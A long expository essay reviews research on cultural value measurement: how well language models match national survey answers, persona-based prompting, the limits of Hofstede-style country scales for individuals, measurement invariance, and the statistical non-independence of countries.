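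The researchers compared country with 15 other characteristics, including education, income, religion, age and sex. For every model, country explained at least about as much of the variation as all 15 together. Country and the other characteristics combined explained 27.8% to 42.8%, depending on the model, leaving more than half unexplained. Country is therefore more useful for prediction than the title suggests. The results support using personal characteristics alongside country, but not in place of it.

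Differences in population make-up did not explain the country gaps either. The researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of the 15 characteristics. If Sweden were closer to the models than Bulgaria only because it had more graduates, for example, this should have narrowed the gap. The spread of the country averages barely changed, with the standard deviation for Claude Opus 4.6 falling from .0315 to .0294.

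The choice of questions mattered more. The survey includes 21 descriptions of people with different basic values, and respondents say how much they resemble each one. On those questions alone, country explained much less of the alignment with the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium than on the full set, though Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. The full set includes more concrete issues, such as adoption by same-sex couples and European unification, where national politics and media probably affect people's answers more. A researcher could therefore make country look important or unimportant largely by choosing which questions to include.

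### Telling a model where someone is from

Developers and researchers often tell a model only a person's country and let it infer the person's values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, compares three kinds of prompt that do this. The first says that the user comes from the country, the second asks the model to answer as if it were a person from there, and the third asks it to predict how a person from there would answer. The researchers measured the distance between each answer and the country's World Values Survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with a plain question in English.

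| Model | User comes from the country | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .007 | .031 | .073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .018 | .019 | .019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .038 | .059 | .075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −.007 | .020 | .034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, and hardly differed from role-play for Claude. The effects were modest. With prediction, GPT-5.4's distance from the survey fell from .343 to .270. Gemini's gain was slightly larger, but covers only the 79% of questions for which it gave a usable answer. The prompts changed answers much more than they improved them. GPT-5.4's answers moved by .261 on average when it made predictions, but came only .073 closer to the survey.

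The small effect for the first prompt is not necessarily a failure, because a user who mentions living in Egypt hasn't asked for the typical Egyptian opinion. The researchers take no position on whether a model should adapt to such a remark.

The study compared the models with whole countries and did not test whether they could distinguish between people in the same country. Its distance measure can still be interpreted for individuals, because each model gave one answer where the country has a spread of answers. For a question with ordered options, the distance is the average gap between the model's answer and each respondent's, as a fraction of the scale. For a question with unordered options, it is the share of respondents who chose a different answer from the model's. GPT-5.4's distance of .270 is therefore roughly the average error from attributing its predicted answer to everyone in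 the country.

Some of that error is unavoidable. Suppose half of a country chooses 1 on a four-point question and half chooses 4. The average gap is 1.5 points, half the length of the scale, whichever answer the model gives, so no prompt can improve the score. On any ordered question, the best single answer is the country's median, so a model that always gave the median would get the best possible score while attributing the same answer to everyone in the country.

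The gains were largest on subjects such as religiosity and gender roles, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy. A country label can't help much on a question where countries hardly differ, and the gains partly fit this pattern. Religion has a high between-country share and trust a moderate one (11% in Palikot and colleagues' estimates). Gender roles fit less well, because Palikot and colleagues found views on gender fairly similar across countries.

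### Grading advice against a national average

The study of prompts at least used the same survey questions for the model and the country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) instead compared advice to individual users with national averages. The audit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on topics such as arranged marriage, caring for parents and disagreeing with a manager. Some prompts added a sentence such as "I am from India", and some were in the country's language. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the two sets of ratings correlated at .575.

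Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure calculated from the user's country's average on a related World Values Survey question. On average, the replies were .76 points more individualist than these figures, with the largest gap for Nigeria (1.85). Japan was the only country for which the replies were less individualist (−.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan as a group-oriented society.

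The audit labels its country figures for question 71 as attitudes to authority and those for question 45 as attitudes to divorce, but in the wave 7 questionnaire question 71 is about confidence in the government, and the divorce question is number 185. The rescaling is also doubtful. On the question labelled as divorce, Nigeria gets exactly 1 and Japan exactly 5, probably because the calculation stretched the averages so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. That would make countries look much further apart than their people are. The audit explains such values as averages at the very end of the response scale, which would require every Nigerian respondent to have chosen one extreme and every Japanese respondent the other.

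The stretching also affects the main results. Japan's figure is 5, the highest possible score, on four of the ten dilemmas, so its gap on those four can only be zero or negative. Part of the apparent stereotype about Japan therefore comes from the scale. Nigeria's figure is 1, the lowest possible score, on the two marriage dilemmas, so its gap on those can only be zero or positive.

Even if the country figures were perfect, the comparison would attribute a national average to someone who has already said what she thinks. In one dilemma, a woman whose husband expects her to stop working says "I do not want to give up my career." A reply that supports her may be far from the Indian average and still fit the values of the Indian woman who asked. Her statement is much better evidence of those values than her nationality. Every dilemma describes a person in conflict with family, community or someone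 in authority, so these users may well differ from their compatriots on the very values the audit measures.

The audit shows that a country label changes the advice. For English prompts, the advice had an average individualism rating of 4.23 without a label and 3.71 with one. Jeripity Venkata accepts that this is a finding about the models' behaviour, and that the audit did not measure what users from each country want. A researcher would have to ask those users to find out whether the change is an improvement.

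### Personas from individual answers

Another approach replaces the country label with information about particular people. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) take a real World Values Survey respondent's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turn each answer into a sentence about that person's values. A model reads the resulting description and gives a probability for every possible answer to a new question. The researchers then average these probabilities across many respondents from the same country.

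The method was also tested on 35 other survey questions in ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, with models from several developers. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the country's average answer more accurately than a country label or a description of someone's age, sex and education. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, where the simpler prompts did badly. Adding nationality helped a lot when a persona contained only demographic facts, but made only a modest difference to a value persona. Much of the information the models got from the country label was therefore about values, which individual answers supply more directly.

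Some of the test questions are close to the ones used to build the personas. Predicting how important religion is to someone is easy when the persona already states how important God is to them. The method also needs survey records from the country, so it can't replace a survey there, though it may help estimate answers to questions the survey left out.

The simulated answers were still less varied than real ones. Abels and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the probability $p_k$ that a persona gives to each answer $r_k$:

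$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 spreads the probability over more answers. That alone would usually pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so $\beta$ is chosen to keep the persona's average where it was. After this step, the spread of simulated answers was much closer to that of human answers.

The correction widens the spread of answers without moving the personas' average answers further apart. If one persona averages 4 on a ten-point question and another averages 8, those averages stay the same, but each persona gives a wider range of answers. Real populations vary largely because people hold different views, whereas the correction adds variation by making each persona less predictable. Bang and colleagues found a similar problem with other fixes, which mostly added noise.

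These personas come from individuals, but Abels and colleagues measured accuracy on country averages, and they caution that success there does not imply accurate predictions for individuals. If a model swapped the answers of a devout respondent and a secular one, the country average would not change. The survey data would support a stricter test because they include the answers that the real person behind each persona gave to the 35 test questions. A researcher could compare each prediction with that person's own answer and check whether the error is smaller than it would be from predicting the national average for everyone in the country.

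## Value scales that work for countries but not for individuals

A hung jury is indecisive because it can't agree on a verdict, but that description may not fit any of its jurors, who have usually made firm but conflicting decisions. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) takes this example from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

A Jordanian may be more or less accepting of divorce than the average Jordanian, but the individual's answer and the national average concern the same attitude. When a scale combines several questions, individual scores and national averages may not measure the same thing. The scale may capture real differences between countries without measuring any particular attitude in a person.

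McSweeney borrows two terms for these mistakes from the psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Ype Poortinga. A "level error" is giving a person their country's score, for example by treating a Japanese woman as collectivist because Japan scores as collectivist. A "structure error" is using a concept at a level where it doesn't apply. If the questions behind "collectivism" don't measure a single trait in individuals, asking how collectivist this woman is would be a structure error.

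### How country averages become a dimension

According to Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, two other classic studies of national culture, Schwartz's and GLOBE (a study of middle managers in 62 societies), used much the same method as Hofstede's. In all three, the researchers looked for groups of questions whose country averages rise and fall together, then named each group, using names such as individualism.

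The scales' names came partly from theory and partly from the data. According to *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, Hofstede started his uncertainty avoidance scale from a question about how often employees felt nervous or tense at work, then searched the IBM survey for other questions that correlated with it. His individualism scale came from a factor analysis of 14 work goals.

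Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has four questions per dimension. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, list those for individualism. Respondents imagine an ideal job and rate the importance of job security, time for personal life, a job that family and friends respect, and interesting work, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). If $m$ is a country's average answer, its score is

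$$\text{Individualism} = 35\,(m_{\text{security}}-m_{\text{time}}) + 35\,(m_{\text{respect}}-m_{\text{interest}}) + C$$

where $C$ is a constant that moves the scores into a convenient range. A country scores high if its people care relatively little about security and their family's respect, and relatively more about free time and interesting work.

Nothing stops a researcher from putting one person's four answers into this formula. Whether the result means anything depends on whether people who care little about job security also tend to care little about their family's respect, and so on for the other questions. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the questions on a scale hang together. For $k$ questions with an average correlation of $\bar r$ (after reversing those that point the other way), and with every question put on the same footing, it is

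$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Researchers commonly want a scale to have a Cronbach's alpha of at least .70. Suppose the four questions have an average correlation of .60 across countries and zero across people in the same country. Alpha is then .86 for countries and zero for people within a country. The scale would rank countries quite reliably, but two people from the same country with the same total might have given completely different answers, and a person's total would not help predict their answer to any similar question.

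### Scores that migrate from countries to people

Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, argue that the Hofstede and GLOBE scales work for countries but not for individuals or organisations. The questions on each scale correlate across nations, but not in the same way across individuals or organisations. They examined five articles from leading journals in organisational behaviour, general management, international business, marketing and accounting, and concluded that the articles projected national characteristics onto individuals or organisations. Five selected articles can't show how common this error is, but they do show that reviewers in several fields can miss it.

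Managers make the same mistake. McSweeney retells a story about a chairman of DaimlerChrysler who decided against putting a Japanese manager in charge of a plant in India, where most of the workers were Muslim, because he thought "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" don't go together.

A 2011 article by Michael Minkov and Hofstede says that Hofstede's dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", and the GLOBE team told readers not to apply its findings about cultures to the people in them. But Brewer and Venaik, whose earlier work McSweeney discusses, found that Hofstede and GLOBE both ignore their own warnings, even when they define their dimensions. Power distance, for example, is the degree to which a society's less powerful members expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. This sounds like an attitude that each member has, so it is understandable that readers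 take it that way.

Venaik and Brewer (2013), in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, advise against using the scores to infer the behaviour or preferences of managers, organisations or any other person or group within a country. McSweeney goes further and objects to the claim that national culture causes individual behaviour. He points out that the questionnaires don't observe behaviour, so no analysis of the answers could show that culture causes it. He is right, but the scores can still be useful for describing countries.

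The best argument for keeping these scales is that they agree with other evidence about countries. Smith and Bond cite a meta-analysis with 87 significant country-level effects for individualism versus collectivism and a mean effect size of .46, though averaging only significant results makes this figure somewhat too high. In the online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism*, five measures of individualism and related values, including Hofstede's, GLOBE's and one based on the World Values Survey, correlate with each other at .70 to .92 across 37 countries. The scales do seem to measure something about countries. Smith and Bond accept that the scores describe the context in which people live and can't predict what individuals within a sample will do.

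### Twenty tests without a common trait

*Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na et al., 2010) tested the same idea with behavioural measures from cultural psychology. Ten measures concerned social orientation, which runs from independence (seeing oneself as separate from others) to interdependence (seeing oneself as embedded in relations with them). Another ten concerned cognitive style, which can be analytic or holistic. *Culture and Attention* explains that analytic thinkers focus on an object, while holistic thinkers attend to how it relates to its surroundings.

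Many such measures are indirect. *Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”* describes a task from a later study in which people draw a circle for themselves and circles for the others in their social network. If people draw their own circle relatively large, psychologists take it as a sign of independence.

The social measures distinguished groups as expected. If independence were also a trait of individuals, a person who looked independent on one measure would tend to look independent on the others. But Na and colleagues found only negligible correlations between the measures, and the results for cognitive style were similar. They concluded that a construct can be valid for distinguishing groups without being valid for distinguishing their members, and they applied this to social classes as well as cultures.

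Measures that are unrelated among individuals can still separate groups. Suppose ten tests each show a gap of .30 standard deviations between two groups, and that within each group the ten results are unrelated. Averaging each person's ten results keeps the gap at .30 but shrinks the standard deviation within each group from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or .316, so the groups are now about .95 standard deviations apart. If these averages follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group scores above a random person from the lower one about 75% of the time. But once we know which group someone belongs to, five of their results don't help us predict the other five.

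There is a less interesting explanation for low correlations, which is that the tests are noisy. If two tests have the same reliability $\rho$, the correlation we see between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho\, r_{\text{true}}$$

If two tests each have a reliability of .25, a true correlation of .40 would appear as only .10, though noise distorts comparisons of group averages much less. Negligible correlations could therefore reflect either a weak trait measured by poor tests or no trait at all. Giving the same people the same tests twice would help distinguish these explanations. If their results were stable on each test but unrelated across tests, noise would be a poor explanation.

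This may not matter much in practice, because either way, a few of these tests would provide little basis for calling a single person or language model "interdependent".

### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

Even a scale that works for individuals in one country may not work in another. Measurement invariance is the condition that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in every country. Researchers usually test for it with a model of how people arrive at their answers. If person $i$ in country $j$ has an underlying attitude $f_{ij}$, their answer to question $k$ is

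$$y_{ijk} = \tau_{jk} + \lambda_{jk}\,f_{ij} + \text{error}$$

The loading $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and the intercept $\tau_{jk}$ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to those of the level above it.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
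| Configural | Which questions reflect the attitude | Whether the scale has the same basic structure |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the attitude is related to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average attitudes |

Suppose people in two countries have the same attitudes to divorce, with an average of 5, and that the loading is 1. In one country, the translation of "justifiable" sounds closer to "admirable", which lowers everybody's rating by 1.5 points, so the average ratings are 5 and 3.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every answer doesn't change any correlation within that country, so the scale could have metric invariance and still give a false difference between the averages.

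A test for scalar invariance can detect a bad translation if it affects one question out of several, since that question will be out of line with the rest. If the translation lowers the answers to all the questions equally, the data look just as they would if people in that country really were less accepting, so passing the test is good evidence but not proof that countries' scores are comparable.

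Many published scales do not reach scalar invariance. Smith and Bond mention a six-question scale of contextualism, the belief that one can understand people by knowing their context, which achieved metric invariance across 35 nations. Researchers can therefore compare how contextualism relates to other variables in each country, but ranking the nations by their average scores also requires assuming that the intercepts are equal across nations.

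### The dispute over Inglehart and Welzel's values

The Inglehart–Welzel map starts from a score for every respondent, so it seems to measure something in individuals. In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the map and Christian Welzel's related index of "emancipative values" do so in the same way everywhere. They argued that if the answers reflect an underlying value orientation, they should correlate in a similar way in each country. They found that this doesn't hold outside a small group of rich democracies, and concluded that neither the scores nor their averages are comparable across most of the world.

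Welzel and Inglehart rejected this premise and argued that an index can combine several things without assuming that one attitude produces them all. An index of human development, for example, combines income, schooling and life expectancy without requiring them to have a single cause. In their view, country averages can be valid even when individuals' answers lack coherence, and the way to check them is to see whether they correlate with things outside the survey, such as democracy.

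The comparison with human development supports using the index as a summary, but a summary doesn't explain much. Inglehart and Welzel also have a theory that people who grow up more secure come to put more weight on freedom and self-expression. This theory is about change in individuals, so it matters whether a person who accepts divorce also tends to value having a say in government.

Welzel and several colleagues later attacked the evidence for incoherence as well. They argued that answer scales with fixed ends produce much of it by arithmetic. Take two yes-or-no questions. If half the population says yes to each, the correlation between them can be as high as 1. If 5% say yes to one and 50% to the other, it can't exceed

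$$\sqrt{\frac{.05\times .50}{.95\times .50}} \approx .23$$

even if everyone in the 5% also says yes to the other question. A country where nearly everybody rejects divorce will therefore show weak correlations with divorce, without anyone there having understood the question differently. This seems to me a strong point against reading every failed invariance test as a difference in meaning. It doesn't follow that the averages are fine, since a failed test may have more than one cause.

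The external correlations are now the main support for the averages. Later critics, including Bart Meuleman and Ronald Fischer with their colleagues, answered that these correlations can't rule out systematic bias. They can, however, limit how much random bias there could be. If half the variation between country averages were random bias, unrelated to any other variable, the averages could correlate at most $\sqrt{.50}$, or .71, with any outside variable. A correlation of .80 would therefore show that random bias makes up less than half the variation.

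But suppose the bias depends on national wealth, perhaps because people in richer countries are more used to surveys and less inclined to give the answer that sounds respectable. Suppose also that the bias has a correlation of .80 with wealth and the true values have none. If bias and true values each account for half the variation in the country averages, those averages will have a correlation of $.80/\sqrt{2}$, or about .57, with wealth. A researcher could easily take that correlation as confirmation of the index, even though it comes entirely from the bias.

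As Welzel and Inglehart say, a country score can be useful even if the scale isn't coherent at the individual level. But external correlations aren't enough to show that a score is useful, as their critics say. Researchers would have to look for the bias directly, for instance by asking people in several countries what they understood a question to mean, or to rate the same imaginary person from a short description.

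### Hofstede's questionnaire with new respondents

AI researchers often give Hofstede's questionnaire to language models, but it is meant for comparing matched samples, meaning people who are alike in every measurable way except nationality. Hofstede set out this unusual restriction in 2013, in response to a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa. They had given the 1994 version to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates, and were surprised that the scores differed from the ones he had published for the Arab world, which came from 141 IBM employees around 1970. Hofstede called the students and IBM employees "apples" and "oranges". A new kind of respondent can't be expected to reproduce his published scores, though the differences between countries usually come out similar.

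This explains the constant $C$ in the formula. An individualism score of 60 is informative only when compared with the score of a similar sample from somewhere else.

(Hofstede then used the students' scores to explain the antagonisms in Egypt and Syria after the Arab Spring. With between 24 and 89 students per country, all of them at a single university, this is a good example of what his critics complain about.)

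Gerlach and Eriksson tested whether the 2013 version works even for countries. Their data covered the questions for three of the six dimensions, answered by 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. The average correlations between questions in this table were calculated from alpha using the formula given earlier.

| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha across countries | .04 | −.71 | .31 |
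| Average correlation between the four questions | .01 | −.12 | .10 |
| Correlation with the official country scores | .23 | .17 | .28 |

Hofstede's original 1980 scales had an alpha of .77 for individualism and .84 for power distance. On the new version, answers to the power distance questions tend to correlate negatively with each other. Restricting the sample to female students aged 18 to 28, which makes it more uniform, hardly improved reliability. Hofstede had dismissed similar findings about the 1994 version, arguing that the scale had to be reliable because the country scores were known to be valid. That argument holds only if the questionnaire still reproduces those scores, and the new version's scores matched them only weakly.

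The students are probably not the reason, because the same samples' country averages for autonomy values had a correlation of .65 with those from the World Values Survey. Gerlach and Eriksson suspect the questions. Only one of the four power distance questions resembles an original item, and it was the one most closely related to the official scores (.54).

### When one model answers for a country

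In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from American and Chinese developers all 24 of Hofstede's questions. They gave each model the role of "an average person from" one of 20 countries, and asked in 20 languages. They set the models to give their most likely answer, asked three times, averaged the results and calculated a score for each dimension. They compared these scores with the official country scores, which they call the ground truth.

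The formula is designed for sample averages, which can take almost any value between 1 and 5. If a model picks the same option all three times, its average is a whole number. With the 2013 weights, changing the model's answer on job security from 2 to 3 changes its individualism score by 35 points. The average answer in a human sample would have to move by a full point to have the same effect, for example if every respondent chose the next option. Asking the model three times doesn't fix this, because its nearly identical answers aren't equivalent to answers from three people.

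A model that answers "very important" to everything would get only the constant in the formula as its score on each dimension, because the rest of the score is calculated from differences between answers. Sukiennik and colleagues found that the models' scores for all countries lay close together near the middle of most scales, and describe this as a "moderate" global average culture. Some of that moderation could come from models giving similar answers to different questions.

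Sukiennik and colleagues also rescaled the models' scores to run from 0 to 100. Without the added constant, individualism scores can range from −280 to 280. If the researchers divided by that whole range, two countries 70 points apart on Hofstede's scale would end up only 12.5 points apart, and even real human samples would look moderate.

To allow for the pull towards the middle, Sukiennik and colleagues rank countries by a "deviation ratio". As printed, the formula divides the distance between a country's official scores and the average official scores by the distance between the model's scores and the country's official ones. (Their text instead describes the numerator as the model's own deviation from the average.) Under the printed formula, a model that gave the average official scores for every country would get exactly 1. The United States got 1.99, Germany 1.13 and Bangladesh 0.59.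 Fifteen of the 20 countries were below 1, which means that for most countries the models' scores were less accurate than the average would have been.

Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that the United States is the best-represented country, and that Chinese models give no reason for concern about imposing misaligned values, since they match American culture well. The first conclusion may be true, and other studies using different questions support it. This questionnaire is far too weak to support the second. When thousands of real students answered some of the same questions, their countries' scores barely matched the official ones. If people from a country can fail to match its official scores, a model's failure to match them isn't good evidence that it misrepresents those people, and a match is hard to interpret too.

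*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) interprets such data more carefully. In the study, ten models answered 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages. Asking a model to take a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's than asking in the local language did. But the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The paper relies on average scores and treats culture as the same thing as country, which it calls "a gross simplification". It also publishes results for every question, so readers can compare answers on job security or divorce without accepting that they belong to a dimension.

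A model's "country score" could reasonably be treated as a prediction of how a sample from that country would answer. A fair test would then compare the score with answers to the same questions from matched samples of people, and check whether the model gets the differences between countries right. Measuring its absolute distance from scores originally based on surveys of IBM employees around 1970 is a poor substitute.

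Researchers sometimes want the score to describe the model itself, as when they call a model individualist. They would then need to show that answers to the questions correlate across models, for example that models which rate job security in an imaginary job as less important also rate a family's respect as less important. Correlations across countries can't show this for models, just as they can't for people. Hofstede himself used different dimensions for organisations than for nations. Ten models, three of them from OpenAI and three from Alibaba, are too few to show whether models have their own dimensions.

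## Treating countries as separate cultures

People often call Hofstede's country scores culture scores, so it is easy to mistake a correlation between countries for one between cultures. Someone who finds that individualist countries are more accepting of divorce may report that individualist cultures are. This assumes that a national border encloses one culture and that each country is a separate case, so that 60 countries provide 60 independent pieces of evidence. The second assumption can be false even if the first is true, because people in a country who all share the same values could have adopted them from a neighboring country.

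### Whether a border encloses a culture

Many borders were never meant to follow cultural lines. British officials created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) use this example in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* to argue against equating country with culture. They argue that country can stand in for culture only if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones.

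Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's four original dimensions, covering 32 countries and regions. Depending on the dimension, only 16–21% of the variation was between countries. Occupation, with just seven categories, accounted for nearly half of the variation in power distance, while age and sex accounted for very little on any dimension. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

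Each data point in this analysis is the average of a sample, such as one group of managers, rather than one person's answers. Averaging tends to raise the share of variation that lies between countries. For individual answers to Hofstede's original questions, Taras and colleagues cite estimates that this share is only 1–7%. But the studies also surveyed different kinds of people, such as students in one and managers in another, which makes the variation within countries look larger.

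Taras and colleagues also conclude that nearly every other grouping they tried works better than country. They base this on the F-statistic, which adjusts for the number of groups and so favours groupings with few categories. For masculinity (valuing competition and success over care and quality of life), country accounted for 18.5% of the variation and occupation for 12.8%, yet the F-statistic was 6.2 for country and 18.3 for occupation. Occupation explains a lot of the variation for a grouping with only seven categories, but knowing a sample's country still narrows down its score more.

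Several of the other groupings, such as economic freedom and corruption, are characteristics of countries, so sorting countries by them can't explain more variation than treating each country separately. Where economic freedom seemed to explain more than country did, this may be because economic freedom changed over time or because Taras and colleagues had merged some countries, such as the Arab ones, into a single region.

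People who share a religion may also share a culture across borders. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, compared religious groups using World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. They measured the distance between groups with the cultural fixation index, which they borrowed from population biology. The index is roughly the share of the variation in answers that lies between the groups, so 0 means the groups answer alike.

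People of the same religion and a similar level of commitment gave more similar answers, both within a country and across countries, even when the researchers left out openly religious questions. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A*, White gives the example of Buddhists in Thailand, who share some cultural traits with Buddhists in China. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled each other. The study is therefore good evidence that cultures cross borders, but country was still the stronger predictor, and Norenzayan says the differences between countries were much larger than those between religions.

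### The case for nations

Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, defended treating nations as cultural units by testing whether regions of the same country resemble each other. They used a computer to group 299 regions in 28 countries by the similarity of their World Values Survey averages, without regard to borders. If national culture meant nothing, regions should often have been grouped with regions of other countries. In the seven sub-Saharan African countries in the sample, where one might expect colonial borders to matter least, 58 of the 64 regions were grouped with the rest of their own country.

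Van Pinxteren (2019) reports that figure in *National Culture and Africa Revisited* and accepts the reasoning, but objects to the use of administrative regions. If two ethnic groups with very different values are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the national average and the difference between the groups will disappear. Van Pinxteren repeated the analysis with 187 ethnic and language groups from 26 countries, using the Afrobarometer survey. Of these groups, 67% clustered by country, compared with 91% of Minkov and Hofstede's regions. All 12 Liberian groups clustered together, while Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters.

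The true figure could be higher or lower than 67%. Some of van Pinxteren's groups had as few as 50 respondents, which makes their averages noisy and the groups harder to place. On the other hand, the Afrobarometer mostly asks about democracy and governance, and people who live under the same government may agree on those topics without sharing much else.

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the idea of national culture more ambitiously. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so large differences between individuals don't count against it. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls its members towards a central tendency. In their view, averaging removes the noise around that tendency, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged answers by town or region, most of the remaining variation lay between nations.

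The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose 10% of the variation in an answer lies between countries, 2% between towns in the same country and 88% between people in the same town. If a researcher averages 100 people per town, the last part shrinks to .0088, and the share of variation among town averages that lies between countries is

$$\frac{.10}{.10+.02+.0088} \approx .78$$

Countries can account for a tenth of the variation among people and more than three quarters of the variation among towns in the same data. This supports Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues on one point, since it happens only if towns within a country are much more similar to each other than countries are to each other. But averaging by town removes real differences along with the noise, such as those between lawyers and construction workers or between devout and secular people, because most towns have some of each.

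Their other result is harder for critics to answer. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and social categories generally, explained very little variation beyond what nations already captured. A researcher who can use only one grouping therefore has good reason to choose country. But this doesn't make a country a single culture, and Zambia still has four clusters. A later article, *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024), presents the comparison of societies as a separate tradition from the study of individual minds, with its own goals. That tradition still requires the societies it compares to be separate cases.

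### Galton's problem

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor published a comparison of marriage customs across many societies. The statistician Francis Galton objected that societies which got a custom from a common source are copies of one original, so counting each as new evidence that two customs tend to occur together would count the same event several times. Researchers now call this Galton's problem, or the non-independence of nations when the cases are countries.

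Suppose 20 countries form four groups of five neighbours. In each group, one country settled whether it accepts divorce and whether it mostly drinks tea or coffee, and the other four copied it on both. Two of the groups accept divorce, and two drink tea. If tea has nothing to do with divorce, there are six equally likely ways to choose the two tea-drinking groups. Two of the six produce a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so the chance of a perfect correlation is one in three. A researcher who treats the 20 countries as separate cases would calculate the chance as 1 in 92,378, and would probably look for an explanation linking tea to divorce.

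Neighbours don't need to copy everything for this to happen. If there are $n$ countries in groups of $m$, and the correlation between neighbours is $a_x$ on one variable and $a_y$ on the other, the number of independent cases is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,a_x a_y}$$

If neighbouring countries copy each other perfectly on both variables, the 20 countries provide only as much information as four independent ones. If the correlation between neighbours is .80 on both variables, they provide as much as five or six. If neighbours are alike on only one variable, all 20 count as independent. The risk of overcounting is therefore greatest when both variables have the same geographic pattern, as religion, wealth and attitudes to sex often do.

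Countries can also be alike because they share ancestors, even when they are far apart. Tonga and Tuvalu are over 1,500 kilometres from each other, but their languages and customs descend from a common Polynesian population. Spain and Portugal passed on much of their culture to South America. Within Europe, a study described in *Ancestry, Language and Culture* found that genetically closer populations gave more similar answers to 430 World Values Survey questions. (Genetic distance here tracks how much history two populations share, and the result doesn't show that genes cause values.)

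*Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* (Roberts and Winters, 2013) shows how easily cross-national data produce spurious correlations. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, but they also have more serial killers and rampage killers. The correlation between chocolate and laureates was no longer significant after controls for national income and climate. But controls don't always remove a spurious correlation. The one in the paper's title, between the number of languages in a country and the number of traffic accidents, remained after controls for many factors.

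### How often researchers allow for it

The most thorough study of this problem for values is Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson's *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (2023). They first measured how much of the variation between countries follows geography or shared ancestry, and found that over half did for several measures of values and economic development. Ancestry clearly mattered for all four of their value measures: the two scores behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, individualism, and tightness (how strictly a society enforces its norms). The evidence for geography was strong only for the score that runs from traditional to secular values.

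They then examined the 100 cross-national articles with the most citations per year, half on economic development and half on cultural values. At least one analysis included some control for non-independence in 42% of the articles on development and 8% (four of 50) of those on values. Of the individual analyses, about 5% and 1% included such a control. Newer articles were no more likely to include one than older articles, and articles in prestigious journals were slightly less likely to.

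To find out how much this matters, Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations. They gave each nation two variables with no causal connection, but made nearby or related nations similar on both. A sound method should report a relation between the variables in about 5% of such data sets. The table shows the rates when dependence between nations accounted for 80% of the variation in both variables.

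| Control | Nearby nations alike | Related nations alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude | Over 50% | Little change |
| Language family | Over 50% | 32% |
| Continent | 35% | Little change |
| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | Little change |
| Geographic proximity model | 23% | Still too high |
| Linguistic proximity model | Still too high | Eliminated |

The 36% figure is probably closer to the risk for many value scales than the 77% figure. By their estimates, shared ancestry accounts for about 80% of the variation between countries in survival versus self-expression values, and geography for about 20%. The 36% and 77% figures both assume that the second variable is as dependent as the first.

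### Why regional controls fail

The usual control is to compare countries only with others on the same continent or in the same cultural region. This removes the differences between regions, but countries within a region are still not independent of each other. Portugal is more like Spain than it is like Finland, yet a control for continent treats all three as equally close. A control for language family has the same weakness, since Hindi and Icelandic are both Indo-European. Grouping by continent also separates culturally related countries, such as Spain and Argentina.

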